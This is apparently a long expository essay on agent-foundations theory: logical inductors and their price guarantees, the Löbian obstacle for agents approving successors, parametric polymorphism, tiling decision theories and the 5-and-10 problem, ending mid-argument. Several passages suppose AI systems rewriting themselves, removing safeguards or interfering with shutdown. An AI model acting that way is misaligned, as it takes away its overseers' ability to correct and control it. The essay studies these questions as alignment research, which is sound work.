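Suppose a fast program writes out sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, all provable in PA, but with proofs that get longer very quickly. A₁ might appear on the list after 10 days, A₂ after 100 and A₃ after 1,000. Suppose also that the price of Aₙ on day n is at most 0.90 for infinitely many n.

A trader can buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof to appear, and gain at least 0.10. It then does the same with the next share offered at such a price. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it is never down by more than 0.90, while its total gain grows without limit. This trader exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. A logical inductor must therefore price Aₙ above 0.90 on day n, from some day on. The same argument works for any other number below 1, so Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1.

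The waiting is essential because a trader that bought a share every day would have no limit on its losses, so it would not count as exploiting the market. By day 100 it might have 90 unsettled shares. In a plausible world where those sentences are all false, it would be down by as much as 81, and that figure would keep growing as the proofs got longer.

The trader may have to wait a million years between purchases. The wait doesn't affect the criterion, which depends only on whether the total profit is unlimited, but it means the argument gives no date by which the prices become good.

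### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any deductive process. Their algorithm simulates a market in which every efficient trader takes part.

The algorithm starts by listing the traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has not output a valid order by then, the trader makes no trade that day. The list therefore contains every efficient trader and no others. Trader number k joins the market on day k.

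The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day it checks whether the trader could already have lost a copy's whole budget in any plausible world. If so, that copy stops trading for good. Otherwise the algorithm shrinks the copy's order for the day, if necessary, so that the copy cannot lose more than it has left. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some budget is large enough never to restrict its trades.

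Next, the algorithm adds all the copies into one combined trader, weighting the copy of trader k with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Even if every copy lost its entire budget, the combined trader would lose at most 2 dollars. If one copy's profits were unlimited, the combined trader would get a fixed fraction of them. For trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars, the fraction is 1/32,768, so a profit of a million dollars would bring the combined trader about 30 dollars, and the other copies' losses would reduce that by at most 2 dollars. So if any efficient trader can exploit the market, the combined trader can too.

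The algorithm now only has to keep the combined trader from exploiting the market. On day n, it looks for prices at which the combined trader's order gains at most 1/2ⁿ in any world. These gains never total more than 1, so the combined trader's profit is bounded and no efficient trader can exploit the market.

To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices. The rule takes each sentence's price, adds the number of shares the combined trader wants to buy at the current prices or subtracts the number it wants to sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells it only if its price is 0, so it can't make money. The exact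 prices may not be fractions, but fractions close enough to them keep the trader's gain below 1/2ⁿ. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that meets this limit.

### A market with two traders

A small example shows how prices balance the traders. Suppose the market has a single sentence with price p, and two traders, a bull and a bear. The bull orders 0.8 − p shares, so it buys whenever the price is below 0.80. The bear orders 3(0.2 − p) shares, and a negative order is a sale, so it sells whenever the price is above 0.20. Total demand is

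(0.8 − p) + 3(0.2 − p) = 1.4 − 4p,

which is zero at p = 0.35. At this price, the bull buys 0.45 shares and the bear sells 0.45. If the deductive process proves the sentence, the bull gains 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.2925 and the bear loses the same amount. If it refutes the sentence, the bear gains 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.1575 at the bull's expense. The reasoner that set the price loses nothing either way. The price is an average of 0.8 and 0.2 in which the bear's figure counts three times, because the bear reacts three times as strongly to the price.

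The adjustment rule leaves 0.35 unchanged, but applying the rule repeatedly does not lead there. At 0.50, demand is −0.6, so the price drops to 0. At 0, demand is 1.4, so the price jumps to 1, and from 1 it drops back to 0. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a resting point exists but gives no method for finding it, so the algorithm has to search.

Budgets let the market learn from its traders' results. Suppose the bear had a budget of 0.30 and the bull had plenty. After the deductive process proves the sentence, the bear has 0.0075 left. When a similar sentence comes up, both traders submit the same orders as before, but the algorithm shrinks the bear's order so that the bear cannot lose more than it has left. The price that balances the two orders is now about 0.77, much closer to the bull's estimate.

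A later result shows that every logical inductor can be described as a market of this general kind. If all the efficient traders trade at the inductor's prices with limited budgets, and one more trader always takes the other side, demand balances at exactly those prices. An added trader could balance demand at any prices, but it loses whatever the others gain, so at exploitable prices it would eventually need unlimited funds. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices, so each one's gains are bounded. If the traders are given small enough weights, their combined gains are bounded too, and the balancing trader needs only a finite budget. The result describes only the prices, which a program could reach without simulating a market.

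### Staying ahead of the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all the properties they prove from the criterion, so these properties hold for every logical inductor, not just the one their algorithm computes. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit the market if the property failed.

The argument about theorems priced at 0.90 establishes the property that most clearly distinguishes logical inductors from a plain search for proofs. It applies to every sequence of provable sentences that a fast program can write out. If all the sentences are refutable instead, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.

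For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. PA can still prove each case with a proof that traces the program's run. The sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, so its price on day n tends to 1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input takes until day 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones that he could not prove.

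A logical inductor can also keep up with more than one sentence a day. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences of a fast sequence each form a fast sequence. Applying the theorem to both gives good prices for two sentences a day, and similar arguments work for any polynomial rate.

Logical inductors are also inductively coherent, so on day n the prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" must add up to nearly 1. If the total kept falling to 0.95, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents in total and be sure of a dollar later. In another example from the paper, exactly three of every seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which. The seven prices still add up to about 3, even as new evidence moves individual prices up and down.

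### Frequencies and calibration

Logical inductors also learn frequencies, such as the 10% probability that a distant digit of π is 7. Whether a sequence looks random depends on the observer, so the theorem defines randomness relative to the market. Suppose a fast program writes out a sequence of sentences, each of which PA can prove or refute. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every infinite subsequence chosen by an efficient rule that depends continuously on the market's prices. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

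Suppose the price for a 7 kept falling to 0.05, and a trader bought on those days. Choosing the days when the price is near 0.05 is itself an efficient selection, so a tenth of the shares would pay out, and the trader would make an average profit of about 0.05 per share. This argument assumes that the distant digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved.

A stronger version of the theorem covers the delays that made simpler learning methods fail. Garrabrant and colleagues use a logical version of the repeated coins, with blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where every sentence in a block is the claim that the same remote digit of π is even. Here too, the share of true sentences never converges. The theorem therefore applies only to selections that place limited weight on the sentences between a prediction and the time when its result could be known. If no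 such selection beats 50%, the price still tends to 0.50.

This example also shows why calibration is hard to guarantee. If a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, a reasoner that gave each of them 50% will look badly calibrated, although 50% was the right price. The calibration theorem allows for this. Among sentences priced at about 80%, if the share of true ones converges, it converges to about 80%, and if it doesn't, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often. The average error is guaranteed to converge to zero if an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

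### What happens in the limit

The price of every sentence eventually converges. If it kept moving from below 0.40 to above 0.60 and back, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making more than 0.20 every time. The limiting prices are also coherent.

If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is never exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the price tended to 0. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell to 0.50, 25 cents on another at 0.25, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for a dollar in total. Since PA never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is true, and there the trader's net worth grows without bound.

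If a program k bits long can print a sentence that PA does not refute, the sentence's limiting price is at least some fixed constant times 2⁻ᵏ, so sentences that shorter programs can print have a higher minimum. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to theories with infinitely many axioms, a kind of theory that caused trouble for Demski's original prior. A market that starts with only logic gives a positive limiting probability to all the axioms of PA being true together. Conditioning such a market on more of PA's axioms each day produces a logical inductor for PA.

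Conditional prices can be absurd at first. Before its prices reflect how "and" applies to two particular sentences, the market might price "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01, which makes the probability of A given B 1,200%. The definition caps this at 100%. By the theorem, the full sequence of daily conditional prices is also a logical inductor.

If a program runs for ever and PA cannot prove that it does, the price of "this program halts" converges to a value above 0. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0. A logical inductor treats the consistency of PA in the same way. It becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction from PA has fewer than f(n) symbols, but never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

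### Beliefs about its own prices

The market also has to price claims about its own prices. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write out, and consider the claim "on day n, the price of Aₙ is between 0.60 and 0.70". The price of this claim on day n must be close to 1 if the actual price of Aₙ is clearly inside the range, and close to 0 if it is clearly outside. Both the error in the claim's price and the margin needed for "clearly" shrink to zero as n grows.

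The margin lets the market deal with self-referential sentences. Let Lₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of Lₙ is below 0.80". If the price were clearly below 0.80, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above, it would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price tends to 0.80, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 0.80 it will fall on. They compare this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person thinks it is that, at ten the next morning, they will give this very claim a probability below 80%. As the person grows more confident, the claim looks less likely to be true and their confidence drops again, so it hovers around 80%.

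A logical inductor's prices also agree with its predictions of its own later prices. As n grows, the price of Aₙ on day n gets ever closer to that day's estimate of the price Aₙ will have on a later day f(n), where f is quick to compute compared with the number of days it skips. For example, if tomorrow's price is expected to average 0.90, today's price should already be about 0.90.

The self-trust theorem is stronger. Even if a sentence's price is 0.30 today, its price today conditional on its later price being above 0.95 is at least about 0.95. Later prices rest on more computation, so today's conditional prices follow them. This property matters for agents that build their own successors.

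Self-reference requires care here too. Suppose the sentence is "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.50". Assuming that the later price will be exactly 0.50 makes the sentence false, so a good reasoner should give it a probability near 0 instead of deferring to its later self. The theorem therefore uses an assumption that takes effect gradually over a narrow range of prices. Given a later price very close to 0.50, the reasoner then assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.50.

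### The limits of the guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They do not state its running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. Even a small case would take far too much computation. If the day's orders involve 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ ways to make them true or false, and the budget step has to consider every one that is still plausible. If prices are in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible price lists to search.

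Soares answered a similar objection to MIRI's earlier algorithm for inductive coherence by saying that practical algorithms were not the aim. The existing ideal methods of induction could not be computed, so he counted a computable one as progress even if its running time was doubly exponential. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", so even someone with a computer fast enough to run it might not learn why a price had changed.

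There is also no general rate of convergence. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Then we could decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a level and a later day than the program gives for it on which the price is at or below that level. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA, so no program can compute these days. This applies to every logical inductor, including any faster ones that people may find.

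The algorithm gives a finite bound, but it is not much use. The combined trader never gains as much as 1, and the other copies never cost it more than 2, so trader k with budget b can never gain as much as 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The trader that buys theorems for 0.90 or less gains at least 0.10 on each settled share. If it is number 100 on the list with a budget of 1, it can settle fewer than about 8 × 10³¹ shares before the low prices must stop. The bound doesn't count the cheap theorems that the trader passes over while it waits for a proof.

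The criterion also doesn't constrain prices over any finite period. If one changes a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any way, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. One could equally make a market completely certain of every false sentence for its first billion years. Traders would make huge but finite profits in that time. So no record of past prices, however long, can show whether a system satisfies the criterion. A system that satisfies it may still be certain of something false, without proof, when someone has to rely on it.

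Finally, the guarantees depend on which traders are allowed. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely for mathematical convenience. If traders had only n² steps on day n, the market could be faster but might miss patterns that take n³ steps to find. Even with polynomial-time traders, it may never detect a pattern that takes 2ⁿ steps to spot on day n. The market also needs far more computing time than any one trader, because it sets each day's prices by running many traders and then searching for a balance. A very slow reasoner can therefore avoid being exploited by much faster ones, but the criterion does not cover opponents with as much computing power as the reasoner.

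### Are limits the right thing to study?

In 2016, before *Logical Induction* came out, the funder Open Philanthropy had reviewers assess several MIRI papers. One internal reviewer read *Inductive Coherence* and objected to the whole approach of studying behaviour in the limit, writing, "I want to know if a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not." In the reviewer's view, a system with excellent behaviour in the limit could be dangerous on a finite budget, because it might be certain of something it had not proved. The reviewer also thought a system could miss some class of patterns and still be perfectly safe, if it is well calibrated and stays suitably uncertain about what it cannot prove.

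The reviewer's example of better research came from Q-learning, a common method for training AI systems by trial and error. Q-learning estimates how valuable each action is and uses the highest estimate, which is systematically too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error of about 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. A variant called double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value, and it also improved the performance of deep learning systems. Research like this fixes a specific fault in a system that people use, and the fix can be tested immediately.

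Soares agreed that such research was "a good place to focus efforts". He thought machine learning researchers were well placed to do it without MIRI, and that MIRI could add more by working on problems those researchers would probably neglect. On the danger of unproved certainty, he said the research used simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, and did not aim for perfection. He suspected that the real disagreement was about whether dedicated research could change how people build AI as much as the shift from hand-written expert systems to deep learning did, and whether safety required such a change.

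Logical induction is a much stronger result than the paper under review, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's objection. The theorem about changing finitely many days confirms the worry about finite budgets in its most extreme form, and Soares doesn't claim otherwise in his reply. He argues that the theory could help people understand and design other systems, which is a separate claim from saying a logical inductor would be safe to run. To meet the reviewer's demand, someone would need to prove bounds for a particular algorithm on a restricted class of questions. The proof that rules out a general rate of convergence doesn't rule out such bounds, because it concerns all provable sentences at once. Garrabrant and colleagues list the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

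## An agent that must trust the system it builds

An AI system may one day design its own replacement, or rewrite itself into something more capable. It would then have to judge whether the new system is safe. The new system's behaviour follows from its source code, which the old system can read, but the old system has no time to work out everything the code will do. It would therefore have to make this judgement under logical uncertainty.

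In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) suggest that humans may build only a generally intelligent system, which would then create a superintelligent system or become one. They consider this a likely route to smarter-than-human AI, and the outcome would depend on how well the first system reasoned about the second. In their comparison, engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI general would run a whole war and invent strategies that nobody had listed in advance.

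The older system can't check its successor by computing what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would know all the successor's choices, and the successor would not be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter agent within this limit. People do it when they expect a chess program to beat them without knowing which moves it will play.

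Soares and Fallenstein suggested studying the problem first with agents that rely on formal proof, since engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

### A program that accepts chocolate

*Working through a small tiling result* uses a very simple model. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it the source code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program to accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but every successor down the line must accept the chocolate too. In a real system, accepting the chocolate might stand for leaving a safeguard switched on.

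A program is good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. A non-circular version of this definition says that a program is good if, in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next, all the programs accept the chocolate. Suppose T is a system of axioms such as PA. A program called Bot accepts the chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y exactly when T proves that Y is good.

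Anyone who trusts T can see that Bot is good, because it accepts only successors that T proves good. But suppose someone offers Bot an exact copy of itself. Bot accepts the copy only if T proves that Bot is good, which comes down to proving the following inside T:

for every program Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good.

Bot and its copy both act only on proofs in the same system, T. To approve the copy, Bot therefore has to establish that proofs in T are reliable.

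### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem rules this out. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) states it, whenever PA proves "if PA proves A, then A", PA already proves A. So even though PA's proofs are reliable, PA can prove "if PA proves A, then A" only for the sentences A that it already proves.

If A is "0 = 1", the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves A, then A". Adding "not A" to PA as an axiom gives an enlarged system that proves that PA does not prove A. But PA fails to prove A exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies to the enlarged system too, so it must be inconsistent. "Not A" therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves A.

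A program called Refuser always turns down the chocolate, so T proves from its code that Refuser is not good. If T also proved that Bot is good, it would prove that "if T proves that Refuser is good, then Refuser is good". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that Refuser is good, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove that Bot is good, and Bot turns down its own copy.

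Bot can still accept some successors, such as a program that accepts the chocolate and never accepts a successor. It can also accept one that reasons the same way Bot does but in a weaker system. For example, if Bot uses PA plus the axiom "if PA proves that a program is good, then it is good", it can approve a successor that searches for proofs in PA alone, but that successor cannot approve a copy of itself. Each generation has to use weaker mathematics than the one before, although the aim was to build more capable systems. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

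### Adding levels of trust

One way out is to start the agent with a strong theory and have each successor use a slightly weaker one. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the axiom that any program Tₖ proves to be good is good. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, and so on for a hundred generations. The axioms are easy to write, so the agent can start with many more levels, but any finite number eventually runs out. An agent that starts with a million levels and rewrites itself once a second would use them up in less than twelve days.

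A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought a finite tower like this would be easier but less satisfying than the solutions MIRI pursued. The reviewer also suggested a modular agent that improves some of its parts as long as they keep certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help. He agreed that finite towers help in a sense, but said MIRI was not planning to run such agents, so it was not just looking for a tall enough tower. MIRI saw the failure as a symptom of a deeper gap, which was that the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference.

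Fallenstein's idea of parametric polymorphism leaves the number of levels as a variable. Let L(n) be the assumption that n levels of trust are sound. Call a program n-safe if everything in its chain accepts the chocolate for the first n replacements. A new program, Poly, accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor Y if it finds a proof that

for every n, L(n) implies that Y is n-safe.

Such a proof is reliable if one more level of trust is sound, so L(n + 1) is enough to conclude that Y is n-safe. Poly can show that it meets its own standard. It accepts the chocolate, so it is 0-safe. Given L(n + 1), every successor it accepts is n-safe, so Poly is (n + 1)-safe. Poly therefore accepts a copy of itself, and the copy applies the same rule, with no smaller number written into it. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because each step uses one more level of trust than it passes on.

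Poly's designers can conclude that the chain is safe for ever only if they believe L(n) for every n, which Poly's own system cannot prove. Poly also rejects a successor whose good behaviour follows only from, say, L(5), because the proof has to work for smaller n as well. The method suits goals like "never remove the safeguard", where any failure happens at a definite step. But with a goal like "remove the fault eventually", each program could leave the job to the next one without failing at any particular step.

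Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented this kind of reasoning in 2015, in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. HOL is a higher-order logic that computers can use to check proofs. According to the reviews that Open Philanthropy collected, they embedded HOL in itself and used inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist, as the levels of trust. If the embedded copy can prove a formula by assuming that n of these cardinals exist, then the formula is true provided that n + 1 exist. The software automatically produces a proof of this.

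The external reviewer believed it was the first system to support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose theorem prover, and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. But the paper did not apply the method to actual self-updating software, and HOL seemed to contain no program that could check the proofs a new version would bring. An internal reviewer called the work a meaningful step and liked its test problem, an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Soares reported that follow-up work was slow because HOL itself needed development. He wanted to encourage people who verify software to build tools for adaptive systems, and said that making practical AI out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

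### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* tries a different change, to the definition of "good". A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof in T that the successor is good in this same sense. Bot still accepts whatever T proves good. To approve its own copy, it now has to show that

for every program Y, if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good,

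which is trivially true. The new Bot accepts its copy. It also accepts the original Bot and every successor that the original would have accepted.

The drawback is that Bot no longer proves that its successors will accept the chocolate, only that each will have a proof about the next. An outsider who trusts T can follow these proofs down the chain and conclude that every program accepts the chocolate, but Bot can't draw that conclusion. The post acknowledges that the method is also brittle. Suppose a successor accepts Y when T proves that a proof of Y's goodness exists, rather than when T proves the goodness directly. That seems harmless to anyone who trusts T, but Bot rejects the successor because approving it would again require T to prove that its own proofs are sound.

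### What a logical inductor can trust

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, so an agent that needs only high probability may be able to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that many of the same difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics. Logical inductors avoid some of these difficulties, as their self-trust theorem shows.

To apply the theorem to a successor, suppose the successor is the same logical inductor after it has run for longer. Let Aₙ be the sentence "the successor's plan for task n is safe". The successor never goes ahead if its price for Aₙ is 0.99 or less, always goes ahead if the price is above 0.991, and in between goes ahead with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Let w be the probability that it goes ahead. The present agent doesn't know w, but has an expectation of it. The theorem then gives

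expected value of (w if Aₙ is true, 0 if it is false) ≥ 0.99 × (expected value of w) − error,

where the error tends to zero as n grows. If the agent expects the successor to go ahead half the time, it gives a probability of at least about 0.495 to the plan going ahead and being safe. That leaves at most about 0.005 for the plan going ahead and being unsafe. The agent doesn't need to know what the plan is, so this respects the Vingean principle.

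The error term matters when approval is rare. Suppose the agent expects the successor to approve only one plan in a million and the error is still one in 100,000. The right-hand side is then negative, so the inequality would hold even if the agent believed that every approved plan was unsafe. As with the other guarantees for logical inductors, there is also no bound on how long the error takes to become small.

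The theorem covers only a successor that is the same market with more time to compute. It gives no guarantee to an agent that designs a new kind of system, even a better one. It also requires "safe" to be defined already as a logical sentence, and writing that definition may be the hardest part of the problem.

Finally, the theorem is about what the agent believes, but the agent must also decide whether to build the successor. To do so, it compares what would happen if it built the successor with what would happen if it didn't. If it almost never builds successors, its estimate of what would happen if it built one is a ratio of two tiny probabilities, and small errors in either can change the estimate enormously. If the estimate is too low, the agent doesn't build the successor and so never discovers the error.

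### Is ordinary evidence enough?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the obstacle deserved so much attention. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he described the aim as an agent that is willing to modify itself and, with very high probability, keeps pursuing the same goal afterwards. He agreed that reasoning under logical uncertainty raised open philosophical questions.

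One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers agreed with Christiano and expected no serious trouble for probabilistic reasoners that judge themselves by "the same kinds of evidence that humans use about their own reliability". People have never proved that their own reasoning is consistent, yet they make plans that depend on what they will think tomorrow. The reviewer also doubted that anyone would understand practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them, but still considered the question open and said that anyone who thought it was settled had probably not engaged seriously with the argument. A second internal reviewer expected future agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped, and doubted that a problem in the foundations of logic was relevant to them.

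Relying on ordinary evidence avoids Löb's theorem, but a long series of modifications requires a lot of evidence. If a copy has passed 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical bound puts its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per replacement, and the risks are independent, a chain of 10,000 replacements has about a 63% chance of failing. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* proposed reducing the permitted risk with each generation. If it starts at half a percent and halves each time, the total stays below 1%. But by the twentieth generation the limit is about 1 in 100 million, and showing that a copy meets it by testing alone would take about 300 million tests without a failure. The agent would need to understand the design well, in addition to having a test record, though that understanding would not have to be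 a proof.

An agent that judges by ordinary evidence may also decide against self-improvement. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the reasons for humans to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI considering self-improvement. He expects that AIs able to improve themselves will probably recognise this and hold back, though some might miss the danger and others might solve the alignment problem first. This argument does not depend on Löb's theorem, because such an agent would be right to worry even if it could trust its own proofs.

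Soares agreed with most of the first reviewer's points. He noted that humans "manage to more-or-less trust themselves most of the time", said MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and cited logical induction as a recent success.

Soares did not accept the second reviewer's point about heuristics. He argued that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that would fail, and that self-reference causes trouble outside formal logic too, so it helps to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. This is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that trained systems will run into it. The self-trust theorem, which his colleagues proved, is some evidence for the reviewers' view because it shows that a probabilistic reasoner can defer to its later self without contradiction.

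### When would an agent leave itself unchanged?

Abram Demski's recent work moves from beliefs to actions. In a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious. He still considered the wider problem important, even for systems that nobody intends to let modify themselves. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers have to keep denying it that chance.

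*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so the pattern repeats over time. The definition of trust also applies between people and machines. An AI that trusts its human operators in this sense does not want to interfere when they decide to shut it down.

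Many standard ways of making decisions do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would prefer to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this problem by having the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything.

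Demski and colleagues first study a version of UDT that chooses a policy, with a response to every possible observation, all at once. They assume the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles all its future responses in one calculation has no later decisions to trust.

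An older version of UDT chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. It would do better to modify itself into an agent that always presses green. Demski and colleagues prove that this version also tiles if such problems are assumed not to occur, but they admit that the result depends too heavily on that assumption.

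Their strongest theorem gives conditions under which an agent gains nothing by forcing its own later choice in advance. Each permitted self-modification forces one particular action in one other situation, and cannot force further self-modifications. Forcing an action is worth no more than the best action available in that situation. The agent knows that it will choose there by maximising expected value, and the theorem assumes it expects this choice to be at least as good as the best available action. A further assumption rules out coordination failures between the agent's current choice and its later one.

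Demski and colleagues say that assuming so much confidence in a future choice is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent doesn't have to predict its future action, but it has to estimate the action's value as accurately as if it could predict it, which they concede almost violates the Vingean principle. Their theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself. Tiling can also preserve a harmful goal as easily as a good one.

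They want to use logical induction to make the agent's expectations more realistic, but so far they offer only conjectures. One difficulty is that UDT acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. In the January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The paper drops the separate class of self-modifying actions that always work as intended, and treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

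*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption about future choices. Its agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns the value of each pair of actions from the rewards. Errors in these estimates add to the possible gain from self-modification, but the average error over all rounds tends to zero. The main result still assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are statistically independent. One way to remove this assumption requires the agent to explore its environment, which is risky if some actions can't be undone.

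The guarantee also covers only the average incentive to self-modify. An agent could have a strong incentive in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the average would still tend to zero. An agent that removed a safeguard in any one of those rounds might never put it back.

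## Deterministic programs deciding what to do

An agent deciding whether to build a successor has to compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it didn't. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code already determines which it will do. Supposing that it does the other is a contradiction, like supposing that a program that prints 1 prints 0. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. A program that knows its own code can't avoid counterpossibles, because every option except the one it will take is logically impossible.

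The usual theory of "what if" statements doesn't help here. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed judging "if A were true, B would be true" by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement counts as true whatever B is. So if it is impossible for the program to take the other option, "it would get rich if it did" and "it would get nothing if it did" both count as true. Logicians are still working on alternatives. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) draws on a literature that includes Daniel Nolan's 1997 work on impossible worlds.

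Soares describes the whole problem of AI as finding an input that makes a certain function's output large. The input is the agent's next action, and the output is how good the universe will be if the agent takes it. The agent can't compute the function exactly, so it needs a theory of logical uncertainty to estimate its output. It also needs a decision theory to specify which function "if the agent takes it" refers to. Soares found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle.

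### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong with an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. A second program, the universe, pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent can refer to the universe's code and to its own, and it runs three steps:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x dollars, and if it takes the $10 it gets y dollars", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
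2. If the search finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. But in logic, "if A then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, so the sentence is true whenever A is false. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". PA can carry out the following argument from the two source codes:

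- Suppose the search finds a proof of S. By step 2, the agent takes the $5.
- The universe then pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
- The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
- Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

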